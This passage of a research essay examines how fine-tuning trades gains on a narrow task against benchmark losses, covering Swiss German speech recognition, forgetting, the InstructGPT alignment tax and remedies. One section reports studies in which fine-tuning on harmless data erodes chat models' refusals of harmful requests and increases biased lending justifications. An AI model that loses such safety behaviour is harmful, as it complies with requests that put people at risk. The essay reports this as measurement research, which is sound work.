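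An example from Plüss and colleagues shows why this is a problem. The Standard German sentence "In der Abfahrt belegte er den sechsten Platz" means "He took sixth place in the downhill". Swiss German has no simple past tense, so a speaker says the equivalent of "he has taken". A model that keeps the spoken tense would write "In der Abfahrt hat er den sechsten Platz belegt", which is good German. But "hat" replaces "belegte" and "belegt" is an extra word, so the output has two errors against an eight-word reference, a WER of 25%.

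Speakers also choose their own words. Dolev and colleagues found a prompt in another corpus that begins with "derzeit" ("currently"). One speaker said a dialect form of "derzeit", another said "zur Ziit" and a third said "momentan". All three have close Standard German equivalents, and a model that wrote down what the second or third speaker said would lose a point.

This problem affects every model, but a model trained on other sentences read aloud has an advantage. Its training references are also written prose, so it learns to turn a spoken "has taken" into a written "took". A model trained on broadcasts learns the shortened style of subtitles instead. When it shortens a sentence that was read aloud in full, each missing word counts as an error even if the meaning is the same.

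Akeret argues that broadcast-trained models lose points for faithfully representing what people said. That is only partly right, because subtitles are not faithful transcripts. Some of the penalty comes from artificial speech in the test, and some from the subtitle editors' habits in the training data. If those habits are the main cause, the training text is as much at fault as the benchmark.

An independent experiment supports the claim that read-out speech is a poor stand-in for broadcasts. D'Intino and Hutter (2025) collected about 300 hours of speech from 39 Swiss radio and television stations for *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* and held some back as a test set. They compared their corpus with the 343 hours of read-out sentences described in *STT4SG-350* (2023). The table gives the results on broadcasts for a mid-sized version of Whisper and for XLS-R, a speech model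 from Meta.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | WER on broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | None | 27.2% |
| Whisper medium | Read-out sentences | 31.4% |
| Whisper medium | Broadcasts | 19.7% |
| Whisper medium | Both | 19.4% |
| XLS-R | Read-out sentences | 44.4% |
| XLS-R | Both | 24.7% |

The XLS-R model trained on sentences read aloud had a WER of only 14.0% on the matching benchmark. Anyone choosing by that score would have picked a model that did far worse on broadcasts than a Whisper model with no Swiss German fine-tuning.

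Unnatural phrasing is only one possible reason. The read-out clips average about five seconds and have one speaker in a quiet room. The broadcast clips average about 25 seconds and may have background noise and several speakers. D'Intino and Hutter themselves say clip length is a difficulty for Whisper, which works on 30 seconds of audio at a time.

A realistic test set can be unfair in the same way as a benchmark. The references in the broadcast test also follow particular conventions, in this case Whisper's. To save time, the team had the largest Whisper model draft every reference, and students then corrected the drafts. The students were told to change a translation only if it was clearly wrong, and to leave the tenses alone, so where several wordings were acceptable, the reference kept Whisper's. That must have helped the Whisper models and hurt XLS-R, and it may account for some of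 the damage that read-out sentences appeared to do to Whisper medium.

### Real errors and valid rewordings

Akeret counted 13.8 points of a model's 25.6% WER as real error, using a rule-based classifier that sorted the transcripts into four groups. The rules reduced words to their dictionary forms, compared their sounds and recognised 22 sets of dialect synonyms.

| Transcript | Number | Contribution to WER |
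|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,493 | 0.8 points |
| Right meaning, different wording | 2,211 | 10.7 points |
| Partly wrong | 1,805 | 11.8 points |
| Wrong | 241 | 2.2 points |

Akeret puts valid rewording at 11.3 points. Adding the 13.8 points of real error gives 25.1 instead of 25.6. Both figures also differ slightly from the sums of the rows, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the argument. By this count, 64% of the transcripts had the right meaning.

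The share of real errors may be even lower. When Akeret checked transcripts by hand, 40% of those from the "partly wrong" group and 31% of those from the "wrong" group were valid rewordings. Correcting for this lowers the real error rate to 8.5%. However, the check covered only 60 transcripts across several groups, with a handful in each, so the correction could easily be off by several percentage points.

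Human ratings also support this view. Dolev and colleagues ran Whisper, without fine-tuning, on practice interviews between clinicians and patients, and its WER was between 33% and 37%. They then asked 28 German speakers to compare 119 of its sentences with careful reference translations. The average rating for preserving the meaning was 4.36 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with a third of the words being wrong. The raters were students, colleagues and acquaintances who read the text without hearing the recordings. They did catch serious mistakes, such as "something huge" where the speaker had said "something small".

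This is good evidence that WER exaggerates errors in Swiss German, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes the exaggeration worse. Akeret separates valid rewordings from real errors for two fine-tuned models but not for the original Whisper. If valid rewordings also added 11 points to the original's WER, they would explain why that WER was high but not why it changed after fine-tuning.

Training on broadcasts and parliamentary speeches improved the benchmark score of Akeret's final model, so it isn't an example of the disputed case. On all 5,750 items, WER fell from 28.56% for the original Whisper to 25.60%, a gain of 2.96 points. Elsewhere the paper puts the gain at "a mere 0.08" points and uses this to argue that the benchmark hardly reflects real learning. But that figure compares the fine-tuned model's WER on the full test with the original's 25.68% on an easier sample of 200 items.

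In a run closer to the disputed case, Akeret trained the model on one source after another. After each stage, Akeret measured WER on the 200-item sample and had a language model judge what share of the transcripts conveyed the right meaning.

| Stage | Training source | WER | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliamentary debates | 27.12% | 78.5% |
| 2 | Swiss public television, first half | 27.76% | 70.5% |
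| 3 | Swiss public television, second half | 26.70% | 79.0% |
| 4 | Television with subtitles from other providers | 26.01% | 74.0% |
| 5 | Drama and documentary series | 28.93% | 65.5% |
| 6 | YouTube channels | 27.60% | 71.0% |

All six versions did worse than the original Whisper's 25.68% on the same items. Akeret reports no meaning score for the original, so it is unclear whether the six versions also got worse at conveying the meaning.

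The two measures conflict between the third and fourth stages, where WER improved by 0.7 points but the share of transcripts with the right meaning fell from 79% to 74%. Akeret's explanation is that training on the new subtitles led the model to match more words but get more of the meaning wrong. That is plausible, but the fall amounts to ten transcripts out of 200, as judged by a language model, and could be chance. Without the fourth stage, the two measures rank the other five in the same order. On this evidence, WER is a rough but useful guide to meaning.

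### Training on the answers

Models have many opportunities to score better on Swiss German test sets by matching the conventions of the reference text. Plüss and colleagues spelled out all numbers in their test set, so writing "2½" where the reference has "zweieinhalb" counts as an error. A correct word can also count as wrong because Standard German spelling in Germany uses "ß" in some words where Swiss spelling uses "ss".

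Akeret trained six versions of Whisper on the test set itself. The original Whisper's WER on 200 of the items fell to 13.88%. The other five versions already had some Swiss German training. Four of them reached between 16.5% and 18.0%, and the one with the most training, 1,367 hours, reached only 20.91%. Akeret argues that if the benchmark mainly tested understanding of dialect, the version with the most training should have come first. It came last, supposedly because its way of transcribing was already firmly set and it was slower to adopt the test's.

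But some of these scores must come partly from memorised answers, and a further experiment suggests that memorisation accounts for much of the gain. Phi-4-multimodal, which combines a speech encoder with a language model, reached a WER of 3.9% after the same treatment. It could hardly have reached that score by learning the test makers' conventions, because they don't determine which of two equally normal words a particular sentence used. A model that had memorised the sentence could reproduce the right word.

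The order of the results also does not show that the best-trained model understood dialect best. All six versions were trained with the same settings for three passes through the data. A model that has already been through long training may simply change less in that time, whether its earlier training was good or bad. The original Whisper may also already have had some exposure to dialect. An earlier version sometimes transcribed title music as "Untertitel von SWISS TXT", the credit line of a Swiss subtitling company, which suggests that its training data included Swiss television.

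A better experiment would train on half of the test sentences and score on the other half. Conventions learned from the first half would still help on the second, but memorised answers would not. The closest evidence in Akeret is a comparison with a 2024 system from another Swiss group, which trained partly on read-out sentences and was scored on different sentences from the same source. Its WER fell from about 22.4% to 12.1%, a reduction of 46%, the same as Akeret's original Whisper achieved by training on the test. This rules out memorised test sentences as the explanation for that system's gain, but it had also trained on hundreds of hours of real dialect, so some of the gain must have come from recognising dialect better.

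Akeret worked alone, and the paper promotes Akeret's own models as an honest alternative to rivals with better scores. Akeret is sometimes too hard on those rivals. For instance, the paper lists D'Intino and Hutter's result as contaminated, although they scored their models on clips they had held back from training. Some of the same broadcasts and speakers may appear in both their training and test clips, which would make the test easier, but that is a much milder problem than training on the test set.

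### Damage that the benchmark caught

Several of the poor scores in Akeret's study were unrelated to wording. The drama and documentary series in the fifth stage raised WER by almost three points and produced the lowest score for meaning. Akeret found that some of the subtitles contained credits and descriptions of sounds, which taught the model to write words that nobody spoke. A later batch of dialect films from the same streaming platform had cleaner subtitles, and WER fell by 2.28 points.

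The early training runs also made Whisper worse at handling silence. Whisper has a special marker for audio without speech, and on silent recordings the original model gives this marker a probability of more than 90%. In one fine-tuned version, the probability fell to 8.8%. That probably explains why early models filled the pause at the start of test clips with stock phrases such as "Es ist" ("It is").

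Akeret traced the problem to LoRA's scaling factor, which controls how strongly the added weights affect the model. The early runs used 2.0, a common choice for language models. Lowering the factor to 0.2 stopped the invented phrases and improved the benchmark score. The early models would also have invented phrases when people paused in meetings and interviews, so the high error rates were not just a quirk of the benchmark, even though its test clips contain unusually long silences.

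## The view that the model has lost something real

The Jinghpaw team first explained the benchmark drop as forgetting, with the models becoming worse at politics, sport and other specialised subjects after training on stories. This explanation can hold even if the benchmark is flawed, because a test with bad references can still give a lower score when a model gets worse. A model that renders a named pilot as a bat has lost an ability that newspaper readers need. Forgetting is also an expected effect of fine-tuning.

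### How training overwrites old abilities

Fine-tuning on folk tales changes weights that the model also uses for news reports. The training program adjusts these weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. It calculates the loss only on the folk tales.

For a single small step, the effect on an older ability is easy to work out. Let L_new be the loss on the new data and L_old the loss on an older task. The gradient, written ∇L, shows how much a small increase in each weight would raise a loss. A step of size η changes the weights by −η∇L_new, and the old loss then changes by approximately

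−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

If the same changes to the weights help both tasks, the product in brackets is positive and the old loss falls. If a change that helps one task harms the other, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates ∇L_old, so it doesn't penalize damage to the older task. The original training corrected such damage because news reports kept appearing in the data, but none appear during fine-tuning on folk tales.

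Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced one form of this damage in detail. Training raises the probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, which lowers the probabilities of the other tokens. For token t, the gradient is

(p_t − 1[t = y]) h

where p_t is the probability the model gave to t, y is the correct token, and h is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The term 1[t = y] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A token that is common in the new text goes down a little at most steps and up whenever it is the right answer. A token that never occurs in the new text only goes down. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales up small pushes that keep going in the same direction.

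To test this, Han and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, code or Korean and measured the loss on other kinds of text. They also counted how much of the other text consisted of tokens that were rare or absent in the new training data. These are the results for a model with 410 million weights:

| New training data | Share of other text made up of rare tokens | Rise in loss on other text | Equivalent fall in the typical probability of the correct token |
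|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 4% |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 8% |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 48% |

The order was the same in two other models. In a separate experiment on Korean, the team froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to rare tokens. This prevented between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the output weights made little difference when the new data was ordinary English instructions.

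Folk tales contain few words for parliaments or motor racing, so this mechanism may have contributed to the Jinghpaw drop. Nobody has checked, but counting the FLORES+ words missing from the folk tales would be a simple start.

### Why small bodies of authentic text are risky

A small corpus covers only a few of the things a model could do before, so it has no examples that would help the model keep most of its older abilities. Developers also tend to train on the same few examples many times. The Jinghpaw team allowed up to 20 passes through its data. After the first few passes, a model may have learned most of what applies to other texts, and it can then reduce its loss only by overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of those sentences.

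Authentic text also tends to differ from what the model would have written itself, so training on it can shift the model's output probabilities further. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that larger shifts on the new task went with larger falls in scores on older tasks. The shift, measured as KL divergence, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in language models.

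For the small experiment, they trained a network to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. If an image showed an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many sets of training labels were equally correct. The network forgot less about clothes when the team chose the set closest to its existing answers than when they chose a set arbitrarily. A folk-tale translation is also one of many acceptable versions, and teaching a model to produce that version may change the model more than necessary.

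In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues treated any fall in benchmark scores as forgetting, an assumption that critics of benchmarks dispute. The small experiment is less open to this objection because recognising a shoe doesn't depend on the wording of an answer.

### Factual knowledge

Even a few hundred training examples can be too many. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to answer factual questions from memory. The training questions covered ten topics related to places. The team first checked how reliably each original model could complete a sentence stating each fact, then used the results to sort the facts into five groups and trained on each group separately.

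The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on new questions about the same topics:

| Share of attempts in which the original model got the training facts right | After 240 examples | After 1,920 examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.33% | 44.96% | −10.37 |
| Up to a quarter | 57.96% | 52.43% | −5.53 |
| A quarter to a half | 59.32% | 58.80% | −0.52 |
| A half to three quarters | 59.12% | 57.70% | −1.42 |
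| More than three quarters | 53.97% | 55.22% | +1.25 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise a fall of almost 14 points, but that figure seems to compare 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it mixes the effects of more data and different data. For unknown facts alone, the fall was about 9 or 10 points, depending on the set of runs. Facts that the model already knew fairly well did little harm, whether it was trained on 240 or 1,920 of them.

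The larger training set led to more forgetting, which is consistent with the warning about small sets because both sets are tiny. The program went through each set only once, in batches of eight, so the model received 30 updates from the smaller set and 240 from the larger. With the larger set, the model had more time to drift, and nothing in the extra examples protected its other knowledge.

The team then restored the original values of the 20% of weights that had changed most. In the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, accuracy rose from 44.96% to 54.81%. Accuracy on the training questions improved too, so many of the changes had not helped with the new data. These results are good evidence of real damage. The questions had short factual answers, and both amounts of training used the same prompts, so a change of wording is unlikely to explain the gap.

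But the comparison is with a lightly fine-tuned model, not the original. When the team restored 60% of the weights, accuracy fell to about 1%. The mixture of old and new weights may have stopped working, or the model may have stopped giving short answers. The first few hundred examples probably taught it mainly how to answer, which is useful.

### Recognising objects in pictures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and a model has to identify the main object in each from a list of 1,000 categories. Researchers have made several variants with sketches, cartoons, unusual viewpoints or blurred images. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on each of eight variants in turn and tested them on the other seven.

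One of their models began with training on ImageNet alone. After fine-tuning on a variant made up of drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of objects, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 28.0% | 46.7% |
| Photographs converted into drawings | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Original ImageNet photographs | 79.2% | 69.8% |
| Newer photographs of the same categories | 66.4% | 59.2% |

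The gain on sketches is partly artificial because some of those images are also in the training set. Otherwise the pattern is much the same as in the Jinghpaw experiment, with the model improving on material like its training data and getting worse on the standard benchmark. But this model classifies images, so a change in writing style cannot explain the fall. A few per cent of wrong labels would not explain a fall of nine points either, and accuracy fell by a similar amount on the newer photographs.

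Averaged over all eight fine-tuning sets, the model that started with ImageNet alone gained 1.3 points on the other variants. The models that started with the most training data did far worse. Two models of the same design, one first trained on 400 million images and the other on two billion, each lost about 38 points. Their average accuracy fell from roughly 60% to a little over 20%, well below that of the ImageNet-only model.

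Hwang and colleagues concluded that overfitting was not the main cause, because the model that started with 400 million images was the slowest to learn the new data, yet its accuracy on other images collapsed early in the training. The amount of new data mattered more. When they fine-tuned the two-billion-image model on small samples of ordinary ImageNet photographs, it lost accuracy on other ImageNet photographs as well as on the variants, and it lost more when the sample was smaller. They changed the learning rate and the number of passes, but the model still lost accuracy. They could not explain why the models with the most initial training were so fragile.

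These collapses show how severe forgetting can be, but they are a poor guide to how severe it usually is. Training only the final layer lowered the same two models' scores by about two points, which suggests that much of the damage was avoidable.

### A loss despite practice on the old task

Forgetting is more worrying because it can happen even when developers keep the old task in training. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tried to make image models resemble the brain's visual system more closely by training them on pictures paired with brain recordings from people or monkeys who had looked at those pictures. They alternated batches of brain data with batches of ImageNet photographs, so the training still penalised mistakes on ImageNet.

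They measured how closely a model resembled the brain by using its internal activity to predict brain responses, then correlating the predictions with the recordings and adjusting for noise. In a small model, this score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy fell after training on each of six sets of brain recordings. In four other models, the score also rose and accuracy also fell on average.

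The gain was tiny, but the model had not simply memorised one set of recordings, since training on one set usually improved predictions for others, including ones made with different equipment. The experiment therefore avoids two weaknesses of the Jinghpaw study by including the old task in training and testing the gain on data from other sources. The model still lost some ability to recognise objects. The two goals may conflict slightly, although a different balance between them might have reduced the loss.

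### Why a realistic test can miss the damage

Developers often make realistic tests by setting aside part of the training material. These tests then cover the same subjects as the training data, often with the same speakers, translators or recording equipment. A model that fits this source closely will do well on such tests, including the Jinghpaw narrative test, even if it has become worse at everything else.

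In an extreme case, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the model pretrained only on ImageNet, using blurred and otherwise damaged copies of ImageNet's test photographs. Its accuracy on the undamaged originals rose from 79.2% to 99.8%, but its accuracy on newer photographs of the same categories fell from 66.4% to 61.1%. Tested only on the originals, the model would have seemed almost perfect, even though it had become worse at recognising objects it had not seen before.

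Separating training and test data better would expose this kind of overfitting. But a test made entirely of new folk tales still wouldn't measure how well the model handles news reports.

### Safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the data is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 after fine-tuning OpenAI and Meta models on general-purpose instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

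Fraser and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. They fine-tuned two models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, five times each, and in every combination the model complied with more unsafe requests than before. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was much smaller. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when the training data is close to what they would have written.

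In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harmless training data. Refusals of harmful requests fell in 15 of them, by amounts ranging from under one percentage point to 64.5. Separately, they trained a model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on one safety test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer who tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

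Even a general safety test can miss the problem. Seth and colleagues also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate for harmful requests in general fell by only four points. But on questions designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that clumsy training simply broke these models. It describes a model that became clearly better at its new task, summarising news, even though its unsafe-answer rate on the Korean test requests rose by 4.5 percentage points. In another experiment, fine-tuning raised the unsafe-answer rate by 14.1 points, whereas random changes of the same size to the weights had no detectable effect, so the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size.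 Both experiments were exploratory.

Safety tests also have measurement problems, and some reported losses are not real. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained some models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The models often replied to safety questions with a single letter too, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Results with other training data were mixed, and one model became safer.

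Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found an even simpler error. A program that counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" missed those with a curly apostrophe, which inflated one model's rate of unsafe answers several times over. After the correction, fine-tuning on medical, legal or financial data still raised the rate in the two models that had safety training, but by an average of only 3.3 percentage points.

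### When a lost ability matters

One objection to this view is that forgetting matters only when somebody needs what the model forgot. A linguist who wants to translate Jinghpaw folk tales doesn't need a model that can describe a pit stop. If fine-tuning makes the model better at folk tales, the linguist should use the new version, even if it really has become worse at news reports.

Some rough arithmetic shows how this depends on the use. Let w be the share of a user's texts that resemble the realistic test, and suppose the rest resemble the benchmark. Fine-tuning helps on balance if w is greater than

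loss / (gain + loss)

After training on all the data, the smaller Jinghpaw model gained 6.00 BLEU points on dialogues and lost 5.89 on FLORES+ when translating into English. For someone translating a mix of texts like those in the two test sets, the fine-tuned model would therefore be better if more than about half were dialogues. If half of the benchmark drop came from wording rather than lost ability, the threshold would be about a third. These thresholds are rough because a BLEU point doesn't mean exactly the same thing on two test sets.

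The objection is much weaker for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list its uses in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues call the set of earlier tasks "vast or even unbounded". For example, a public translation service for Jinghpaw speakers would receive medical advice, school forms and news as well as stories, and no realistic test set covers all of that. Even if few users care about the sentences in a broad benchmark, a lower score on it may mean that the model has got worse at uses the developer hasn't thought to test.

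A model trained for a narrow task may still need general abilities. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained to plan which software tools to use, and such a model may have to recognise an unrelated request or answer a simple question. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, one model's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% after training, because it got 21 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and only four right that it had previously missed. Another model's accuracy fell from 75% to 46%.

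Not all fine-tuned models lose this much. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), two models trained on German law kept their scores on general tests, and one improved slightly. *TARS* (2026) reports losses of at most two points on a general test after training image-and-language models to identify species and other fine-grained categories. A developer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model's loss is large or small.

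A developer could also keep both versions and use the fine-tuned one only where it does better. That would suit the linguist, who knows which texts are folk tales. But a public service would have to sort its requests automatically, and a mistake could send a news report to the fine-tuned model, which translates news less well.

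## The view that better training removes the trade-off

If one model could do well on both tests, nobody would need to keep two. Several recent studies suggest that this is often possible, and that a drop on the benchmark is often a sign of clumsy training. In one small example, Akeret's gentler LoRA setting stopped the invented phrases and also improved the benchmark score. The Jinghpaw team tried only one learning rate, so clumsy training could also explain some of its results.

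### When two scores must conflict

The gradient arithmetic that predicts forgetting also applies to test scores. Let B be the benchmark score and R the realistic score. A small training step in direction d changes them by approximately

ΔB ≈ ∇B · d

ΔR ≈ ∇R · d

The benchmark score therefore falls if d points more than 90 degrees away from ∇B. Training on folk tales alone can easily produce such a step.

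A better choice of d usually exists. Suppose the angle between the two gradients is θ and the step goes halfway between them. Each score then rises at cos(θ/2) times the rate it would reach if the model were trained for that score alone. At 60 degrees this is 87% of the full rate. At 150 degrees, where the two goals mostly conflict, it is still 26%. It reaches zero only at 180 degrees, where the gradients point in opposite directions. With hundreds of millions of weights to adjust, exact opposition is unlikely at the start of training. It becomes more likely once training has used up the changes that help both scores.

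In practice, a developer can't calculate these gradients on the test items without training on the test. The developer has to use other data in place of both tests, and a training step that improves results on that data may not improve results on the tests.

Every model that somebody could train would be a point on a chart of the two scores, and the outer edge of those points is called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier can improve on one score only by losing some of the other, while a model inside it can improve on both. Nobody knows where the true frontier lies, but Shenfeld and colleagues estimated frontiers by training dozens of models with different settings and keeping those that no other run beat on both scores. A better training method can move such an estimate outward.

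Some of the Jinghpaw models lie inside the frontier, at least on two of the three tests. The larger model scored 24.57 on dialogues and 10.90 on FLORES+ when translating into English after training on the dictionary alone, compared with 22.44 and 4.87 after training on all the data. The gain on dialogues therefore didn't require about six points of the benchmark drop. But the dictionary model was far worse at narratives, and the smaller model did well on dialogues only when the narratives were included in training, so this doesn't show that the whole drop was avoidable.

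*DomainPilot* (2026) describes a language model that could clearly improve at some tasks without getting worse at others. Its developers increased the share of programming examples in the training data by 15% and tool-use examples by 25%, and cut the share of chat by 8%. The programming score rose from 23.2 to 27.0, the tool-use score from 54.5 to 58.1, and the general knowledge score by two points. The old mix had wasted training on material that the model learned quickly.

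### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The best-known attempt to remove such a trade-off dates from 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, had learned to continue web text, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it on requests that customers had typed into a trial page, along with some that contractors wrote. The training had three steps:

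1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

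The team called the result InstructGPT. On prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the team added examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3.

However, plain reinforcement learning greatly lowered the model's scores on public tests. This is an example of an alignment tax, the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to do what its users want. The table shows the scores of the 175-billion-weight models with a few solved examples in the prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage and is scored on how many words its answer shares with the reference answer. The French test is scored with BLEU. In HellaSwag,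 the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | Plain reinforcement learning | With original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

For the models in the last column, the training maximised

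E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average runs over customer prompts x and the model's answers y. The reward model's score is r, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the supervised model assign to the answer. The term with β is a KL penalty, which discourages answers to which the supervised model assigns a low probability. The second average runs over passages z from GPT-3's original training text, so the term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight passages z for every answer y.

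The γ term adds a push towards predicting the old text to every training step, which makes the step less likely to point against the benchmark's gradient. It reversed the whole decline on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the declines on DROP and French. Contractors liked the models with and without it about equally well. The 85% preference was for the version with old text mixed in, so OpenAI kept most of the benchmark performance and most of the gain in preference.

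Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty alone would restore the benchmark scores. On the smallest model, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the model with its starting version only on customers' prompts. The model's handling of French can change while its responses to those prompts, such as marketing copy, stay much the same.

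Mixing in old text has limits too. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Lost ability or longer answers

Part of the loss in benchmark performance probably came from a change in how the model answered. With no examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored 15.79 on DROP, compared with 27.53 for GPT-3. With a few examples, it scored 35.85 and GPT-3 scored 35.27. The supervised model had more likely learned from the contractors to answer in full sentences than lost its ability to read, since a few examples could hardly have restored that ability. A full sentence scores badly when the stored answer is "25 to 44", and the examples showed the model that a short answer was wanted.

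This explanation doesn't account for the plain reinforcement-learning model, which scored more than seven points below GPT-3 on DROP even with examples in its prompt. Either the model had lost some ability, or a few examples weren't enough to override its new behavior.

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) offers some support for the idea that answer style matters. Kim and Seo replaced the reward model with simple rules. For open-ended questions, the rules rewarded long, relevant answers without repetition. For questions with a definite answer, the rules ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. Kim and Seo report that treating the two kinds of question differently made the model more likely to give answers people prefer, while keeping the alignment tax small.

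### What OpenAI's customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues argued that public datasets do not reflect how people use language models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections that present public language tasks as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

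InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. It had also learned from the preferences of the contractors who judged it, although a separate group of contractors gave similar verdicts when comparing it with GPT-3. The result is good evidence that public tasks were poor training data for a model serving OpenAI's customers. It is weaker evidence on whether those customers would have noticed a drop on public tests. Questions about a supplied text, which SQuADv2 and DROP test, made up only 2.6% of customers' prompts, so most customers would not have noticed a loss on those tests. But OpenAI wanted a general-purpose model and treated the losses as worth fixing.

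### Choosing what to mix in

Few developers have the original training text of the model they are fine-tuning, so they have to mix in substitute text. *Finetune Once* (2025) notes that this often protects general abilities but that the best ratio varies by subject. Finding that ratio takes a lot of computation. If a developer tries one, two, three, four and five parts of general text to each part of specialist text, the five runs together process 20 times as much text as the specialist set contains.

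Developers who train a model from scratch can instead add the small specialist set to the original training data. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends doing this and repeating the set 10 to 50 times. In tests on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, models trained this way did better on the specialist text after fine-tuning and lost less general knowledge. For Jinghpaw, only Meta could have done this with the NLLB models, because it trained them.

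The Jinghpaw team's web pairs were mostly Bible verses, which made them a weak test of mixing. News articles in Jinghpaw would be better, if anyone could find enough with reliable translations. News in other languages that the model already translates might also help, though it would do less to preserve the model's Jinghpaw vocabulary.

### Smaller steps

A simpler remedy is to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models, each with three or four billion weights, on about 10,000 medical problems that asked for a value, such as a risk score, based on a patient's notes. They also tested the models on instruction following, mathematics and programming, and averaged the results into a general score. The figures for the larger learning rate come from a summary of the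 paper.

| Learning rate | Medical accuracy | General score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |

The model that scored 2.4 points lower on the medical problems scored 31 points higher on everything else. Someone choosing the learning rate by medical accuracy alone would have picked the model that was worse for almost any purpose.

Lin, Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage. If training improves the model's fit to the new data by Δ and λ is the size of each step, then under their assumptions

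rise in loss on old data ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so they make severe damage less likely without guaranteeing that there will be none. In the experiments, too, smaller steps did not always remove the loss.

The team then compared several further remedies, all at the smaller learning rate:

| Method | Medical accuracy | General score |
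|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| Penalty on large weight changes | 50.6% | 69.7% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8% | 72.7% |
| Less weight on hard examples (FLOW) | 46.9% | 69.2% |
| Less weight on hard words (TALR) | 50.1% | 71.7% |

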